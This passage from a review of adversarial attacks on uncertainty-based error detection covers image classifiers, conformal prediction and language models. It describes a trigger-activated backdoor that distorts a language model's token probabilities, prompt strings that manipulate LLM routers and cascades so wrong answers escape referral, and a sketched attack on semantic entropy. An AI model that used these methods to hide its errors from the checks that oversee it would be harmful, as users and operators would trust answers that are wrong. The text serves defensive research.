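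### Advice for testing Bayesian detectors

Feng and colleagues turned the errors they had found into advice for anyone testing a Bayesian model:

- Attack the loss of the average prediction, not the average of the individual losses.
- Make sure that the attack software does not apply the softmax a second time.
- Fix the normalisation layers, but keep random components such as dropout switched on.
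- Watch the gradients during the attack, because they should not vanish when the attack targets accuracy.
- Increase the distortion limit to see whether the model eventually fails. If it does, check whether misleading gradients protected it at the smaller limit. If it still does not, attack a single fixed network or a few fixed samples from the posterior.
- If PGD fails, try AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks.
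- Design the attack for the whole system, including any use it makes of uncertainty.

The last point repeats Carlini and Wagner's main rule from 2017, but several others address mistakes specific to models that average probabilities. They also help in judging the HMC result, a detection score of 60.16%. Feng and his co-authors did not run AutoAttack, because gradient attacks had already broken the accuracy of every network. By their own advice, that score called for further attempts, such as a larger limit or an attack on a few fixed samples.

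The results also provide little evidence about detection at small distortions. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy at a range of smaller limits and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks, although the results varied considerably with the random seed and training settings. They did not measure selective accuracy at those limits, but suggested it for later research. They also left open how well an attack would transfer from a model built without access to the defender's posterior.

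### What later researchers took from the results

Bortolussi and colleagues, whose claims about accuracy drew criticism, accept in their revised paper that carefully made attacks easily fool methods that use uncertainty to detect adversarial examples. Their argument is now about how hard it is to make a Bayesian network give the wrong label at all.

Independent researchers have cited the 2024 attack as evidence that Bayesian models need a defence of their own. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, list PGD+ among the attacks showing that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness. Feng and colleagues had called for a form of adversarial training that remains consistent with Bayesian inference, after finding that existing versions change the training objective in ways that no longer approximate the original posterior. Arce and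 colleagues propose one that treats the attacker's behaviour as another unknown. If an attacker might turn a training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ into $x_i'$, the posterior over the weights $\theta$ becomes

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x_i' \mid x_i, \theta}\left[p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)\right]$$

Weights now receive high probability only if they predict the right label on average across the altered inputs the attacker might produce. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the attack is known with certainty and the network has one fixed set of weights. The defence depends on how well the assumed distribution of attacks covers what a real attacker would do. That distribution would have to include attacks that also lower the network's uncertainty.

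## 2024 to 2026: newer detectors and the confidence of language models

Researchers still publish evidence that uncertainty rises on adversarial images. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), a dropout network that recognises landmines and other unexploded ordnance had an uncertainty of 0.222 on one natural image. A one-step gradient attack raised this to 0.278 with a perturbation limit of 0.001 and to 0.555 with a limit of 0.05. The attack targeted only the classifier, as in the tests of 2017, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if an attacker also tried to lower the uncertainty.

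Other models become more certain even under ordinary attacks. The three attacks that lowered CLIP's entropy on most datasets ran for 100 steps with a perturbation limit of 1/255. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* proposes a training method, UCAT, that restores higher entropy on attacked images, but those attacks also target only accuracy.

### Evidential networks and other new detectors

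Some newer detectors use evidential networks, which output a Dirichlet distribution in a single pass, as Malinin and Gales's Prior Networks did. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a detector for vision sensors, recommends them because dropout and ensembles usually need several passes. For each class $c$ the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_c$, which is never negative, and the Dirichlet parameter is $e_c + 1$. With $K$ classes, a common uncertainty score is the vacuity:

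$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_c (e_c + 1)}$$

With ten classes, the vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when one class has 90 units of evidence and the rest have none. The vacuity is the same whichever class receives the evidence, so an attacker can lower it by adding evidence for a wrong class.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) examines whether vacuity can detect fast gradient sign method attacks on CIFAR-100, which is a weak test. It also reports that adversarial training of evidential networks can become ineffective, depending on how heavily the loss penalises evidence for wrong classes. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a form of evidential adversarial training for classifiers that can reject inputs.

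Results against standard attacks can be very good. *USAD* (2026) presents a statistical detector that takes uncertainty into account. At the third smallest of eight distortion limits, its detection rate was above 96% against both AutoAttack and the basic iterative attack. At the smallest, the rate was 74.8% against AutoAttack but only 19.6% against the basic iterative attack. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack against a classifier, so a defender cannot assume that the attack that most reduces accuracy is also the hardest to detect.

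*Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a different signal, the shift that adversarial images cause in a vision transformer's attention. These models divide an image into patches and learn how much attention to give each one. The detector had an area under the ROC curve above 0.95 for each of six common attacks. Scores this high have often collapsed once attackers searched for images that also fooled the detector.

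*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports attacks on the uncertainty of Bayesian networks trained on MNIST with variational inference. One attack raised the predictive entropy of MNIST digits, and another lowered the entropy of letters from notMNIST, which the models had not learned. Lowering entropy was harder, but at a limit of 0.5 the letters had almost the same entropy as the digits. When a filter kept only the lowest-entropy inputs, accuracy on those inputs fell sharply at every threshold. As in Feng and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar images, the attacker did not also have to change the prediction.

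### Conformal prediction sets under attack

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels, and a larger set indicates more uncertainty. The defender chooses a coverage level, such as 90%, and uses held-out images to set a threshold. In one simple method with 99 such images, the threshold is the tenth-lowest probability that the model gave to an image's true label. For a new image, the output includes every label with at least that probability. This set contains the true label at least 90% of the time on average if new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

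An attacker breaks that condition. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the model assigns a photograph of a dog 0.6 for dog and 0.3 for wolf, so the set contains both labels. If the attacker alters the photograph so that the model assigns 0.97 to cat, the set contains only cat. A set with one label is the most certain output the method can give, but here that label is wrong. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) defines the attacker's goal as removing the true label from the set.

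*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead describes an attack that makes prediction sets larger. The attack searches for the image that maximises a smooth approximation of the number of classes scoring at least as high as the true one. Larger sets are less informative, but they also make the uncertainty visible, so the attack does not hide errors.

Some conformal methods come with guarantees against attack. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that standard prediction sets lose their coverage under changes of limited L2 size. They restored it by combining randomized smoothing with a modified threshold, and later researchers made the resulting sets smaller. A valid guarantee holds for every change within the limit, whatever the attacker knows. However,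 it only ensures that the set will usually contain the right label, so when the set is large, someone else must still decide among the labels.

### Four signals in language models

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers use four main signals to judge whether an answer is reliable:

- Token probability is the probability the model gave to the tokens it produced, or the entropy over the possible answers in a multiple-choice question.
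- Stated confidence, also called verbal confidence, is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is.
- Agreement between samples is the share of repeated, randomly sampled answers that match.
- Semantic entropy is the entropy over the meanings of sampled answers.

Token probability has a weakness for open questions. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains, it mixes uncertainty about what to answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it. To compute semantic entropy, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy over the groups. If $p(C_k)$ is the estimated probability of group $C_k$, in the simplest version the share of answers that fall into it, the score is

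$$H = -\sum_k p(C_k) \log_2 p(C_k)$$

Suppose we ask a model ten times who wrote a particular novel, and it words each answer differently. If all ten answers name the same author, the semantic entropy is 0. If six name one author and four name another, it is 0.97 bits.

Semantic entropy is also 0 if all ten answers name the same wrong author. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that methods that compare meanings offer little evidence in this case. Its method adds token probabilities from the same samples, but the paper reports that consistently confident errors remain hard to identify. Dropout detectors have the same limitation.

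### How text changes the attack

Gradient descent cannot edit text directly, because a word cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made 1% brighter. Some attackers use gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then run the model to see which works best. Others need only the model's output, and delete words one at a time to find which affect it most.

Sampling increases the computation needed for each trial. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that semantic entropy requires several answers to the same question, and that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so an attacker who scored 1,000 candidate inputs directly could need 10,000 answers and 45,000 comparisons. The paper's Bayesian estimator reduces the number of answers needed by 41% on average, which would help attackers as well as defenders.

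There is also no agreed measure of a small change to text. Changing "largest" to "smallest" alters one word of a question but reverses its meaning. A meaningless string added to the end may be obvious to a reader but leave the question's meaning intact. Some researchers require a minimum score for similarity in meaning, while others add a string of fixed length and leave the original text unchanged. Success rates from different papers are therefore harder to compare than those for attacks on images with the same L-infinity limit.

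### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a language model without changing its training. They altered the user's question, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or a worked example in the prompt. The attacker saw only the model's written output and searched for changes that lowered its stated confidence while keeping the meaning of the altered text similar.

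Obadinma and Zhu began with adversarial sentences that other researchers had made to cause wrong answers. These sentences reduced accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. Obadinma and Zhu describe this as robustness, but it is a failure for a defender who relies on low confidence to catch errors, because the model makes more mistakes and reports almost the same confidence.

In another test, removing words from questions in order of importance changed average confidence by less than 15%, even with most of the question gone. The answers changed much more. If confidence changes this little when most of a question is missing, it is unlikely to reveal a few altered words.

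Their own attacks had a larger effect on confidence. When an attack worked, it lowered confidence by about 20 points on average and often changed the answer too. The share of questions affected ranged from under 5% to 85%, depending on the model, dataset and prompting method. They also searched for strings that would lower confidence on many questions at once. The best of these reduced average confidence by 29.5 points in one test, but the average over all tests was 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5. Both are small or old models by the standards of 2026. On the larger GPT-4o, two of the attacks that edit questions lowered average confidence by 4.8 and 6.6 points.

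The defences also caused problems. One defence paraphrases each prompt before it reaches the model, which might remove the attacker's wording. In one test, paraphrasing unattacked prompts raised average confidence by 24.8 points.

These attacks change a model's confidence but do not hide its errors. Confidence fell most where the answer changed, so a threshold would catch some of the wrong answers the attacks produced. Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise confidence, and expected less room to do so because the models were already highly confident. This may make an attacker's task easier, since a wrong answer needs no increase in confidence to pass a threshold. Obadinma and Zhu also found that explicit instructions about confidence caused very large shifts in it. An attack that searches for a wrong answer with high stated confidence remains untested.

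### A backdoor in the token probabilities

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, attacked training instead. They fine-tuned a backdoor into a model, so that it behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the input, such as a short string or a change of writing style. The attacker must be able to alter the model before the victim uses it, for instance by publishing a tampered copy.

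Half of the fine-tuning questions contained the trigger. For those questions, training pushed the probabilities of the answer options towards a uniform distribution. A second loss term trained the model to keep its original answers:

$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, P) + L_c$$

Here $P$ is the model's distribution over the options, $U$ is the uniform distribution, $L_c$ is the cross-entropy for the original answers, and $\lambda$ weights the two goals. With six options, the model might assign a probability of 0.18 to the original answer of a triggered question and 0.164 to each of the others. The model's answer is unchanged, but the entropy of $P$ is almost the maximum of 2.58 bits.

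With the simplest trigger and 2,000 questions, Zeng and colleagues reported success rates of 100% on three models and 97.2% on the fourth, Yi-34B. Any increase in uncertainty counted as a success, so these rates do not show how large the increases were. Outside the training conditions, the backdoor's success rate on Mistral-7B fell to 76.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 57.2% on medical questions.

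Like an under-confidence attack on an image classifier, this attack makes people distrust good answers. The method could in principle push probabilities towards other targets, including false certainty, but the experiments used only a uniform distribution. They also did not test whether a small input change could make an untampered model give a wrong answer with high token probability.

### When low confidence triggers a referral

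Many systems use confidence to decide which model or person should answer a query. In a cascade, a cheap language model answers first, and a decision module either accepts the answer or passes the query to a stronger model. A router chooses between models before any of them answers. Some systems refer uncertain cases to a person.

An attacker can force unnecessary referrals to a stronger model. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found strings that made routers send almost any query to the strong model. The strings worked on open-source and commercial routers, even without access to the router's parameters, and did not reduce the quality of the answers. *Forced Deferral* (2026) describes a similar attack on cascades that take images as well as text. A single pattern around the border of an image lowers the weak model's confidence, so the cascade sends more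 queries to the strong one.

These attacks cost the operator money without making the answers wrong. If people do the second-stage review, the attacks overload them, as under-confidence attacks on image classifiers do.

Suppressing referrals does more damage, because nobody checks the errors that the first stage accepts. For a two-stage cascade, the increase in error compared with using the strong model for everything is

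$$P(\text{stop}) \times (e_{\text{weak}} - e_{\text{strong}})$$

where $P(\text{stop})$ is the share of queries that stop at the first model, and the two $e$ terms are the error rates of the weak and strong models on those queries. If 70% of queries stop early, and the weak model is wrong on 90% of them where the strong one would be wrong on 40%, the cascade makes 35 more errors per 100 queries. An attacker can increase this number by making more queries stop early or by making the weak model wrong on those that do.

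### A wrong answer that the referral system accepts

In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) optimised both goals together. Their attacker adds a string to the query and alternates between adjusting it to target the weak model's answer and adjusting it to target the decision module. When targeting the decision module, the attacker favours changes that leave the weak model's wrong answers unchanged. Feng and colleagues' PGD+ attack had no such safeguard, so lowering the entropy could return an image to the right class.

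The table shows the result for one cascade when the attacker knew all of its early components. The decision module is correct if it accepts a right answer or passes a wrong one on.

| Component | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak first model | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| Decision module | 86.5% | 18.0% |
| Strong second model, used alone | 76.0% | 63.0% |
| Whole cascade | 78.0% | 21.0% |

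Under attack, the weak model was wrong on 84% of queries, while the decision module made the correct choice on only 18%. The module must therefore have accepted a wrong answer on at least 66% of all queries, compared with at most 13.5% before the attack. The strong model would still have answered 63% correctly, but the module sent it few of the queries that needed it. The average cost per query fell by about 10%, so an operator monitoring only for rising costs would not have detected the attack.

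Sun and colleagues argue that a cascade is generally less accurate than its strongest model even without an attack. This holds only if the strong model does better on the queries that stop early. In this cascade it did not, since the whole system scored 78.0% before the attack and the strong model alone scored 76.0%. Their formula for the second phase covers only forced referral, so it is not entirely clear how the attack made the module accept so many errors.

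The attack also transferred to cascades that the attacker had not used in the search. In eight tests on six cascades of open-source models, accuracy fell from 82–86% to 37–53%. On cascades of commercial models, it fell from 91–94% to 74–76%. Filters for unusual text restored some of the lost accuracy. The strictest stopped 79% of the attacks but also interfered with 45.5% of ordinary queries.

The decision module in these experiments was a separate small language model that scored each answer. Other cascades use the weak model's stated confidence, the agreement between repeated answers, or the gap between its most likely first tokens. Sun and colleagues did not attack those signals, and no joint attack on them appears to have been published, nor any attack of any kind on semantic entropy. All four signals in the list above therefore appear to be untested against an attacker who tries to make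 a language model give wrong answers with high confidence.

The computation that sampling requires may not protect the last two signals for long. An attacker with access to the model's probabilities could skip the sampling and raise the probability of one chosen wrong answer, much as Carlini and Wagner stopped optimising dropout variance and aimed for a shared wrong class. If that answer reached a probability of 0.99, ten independent samples would all repeat it about 90% of the time, and the semantic entropy would then be zero. Someone still has to test whether an attacker can find such an input without obviously changing the question.
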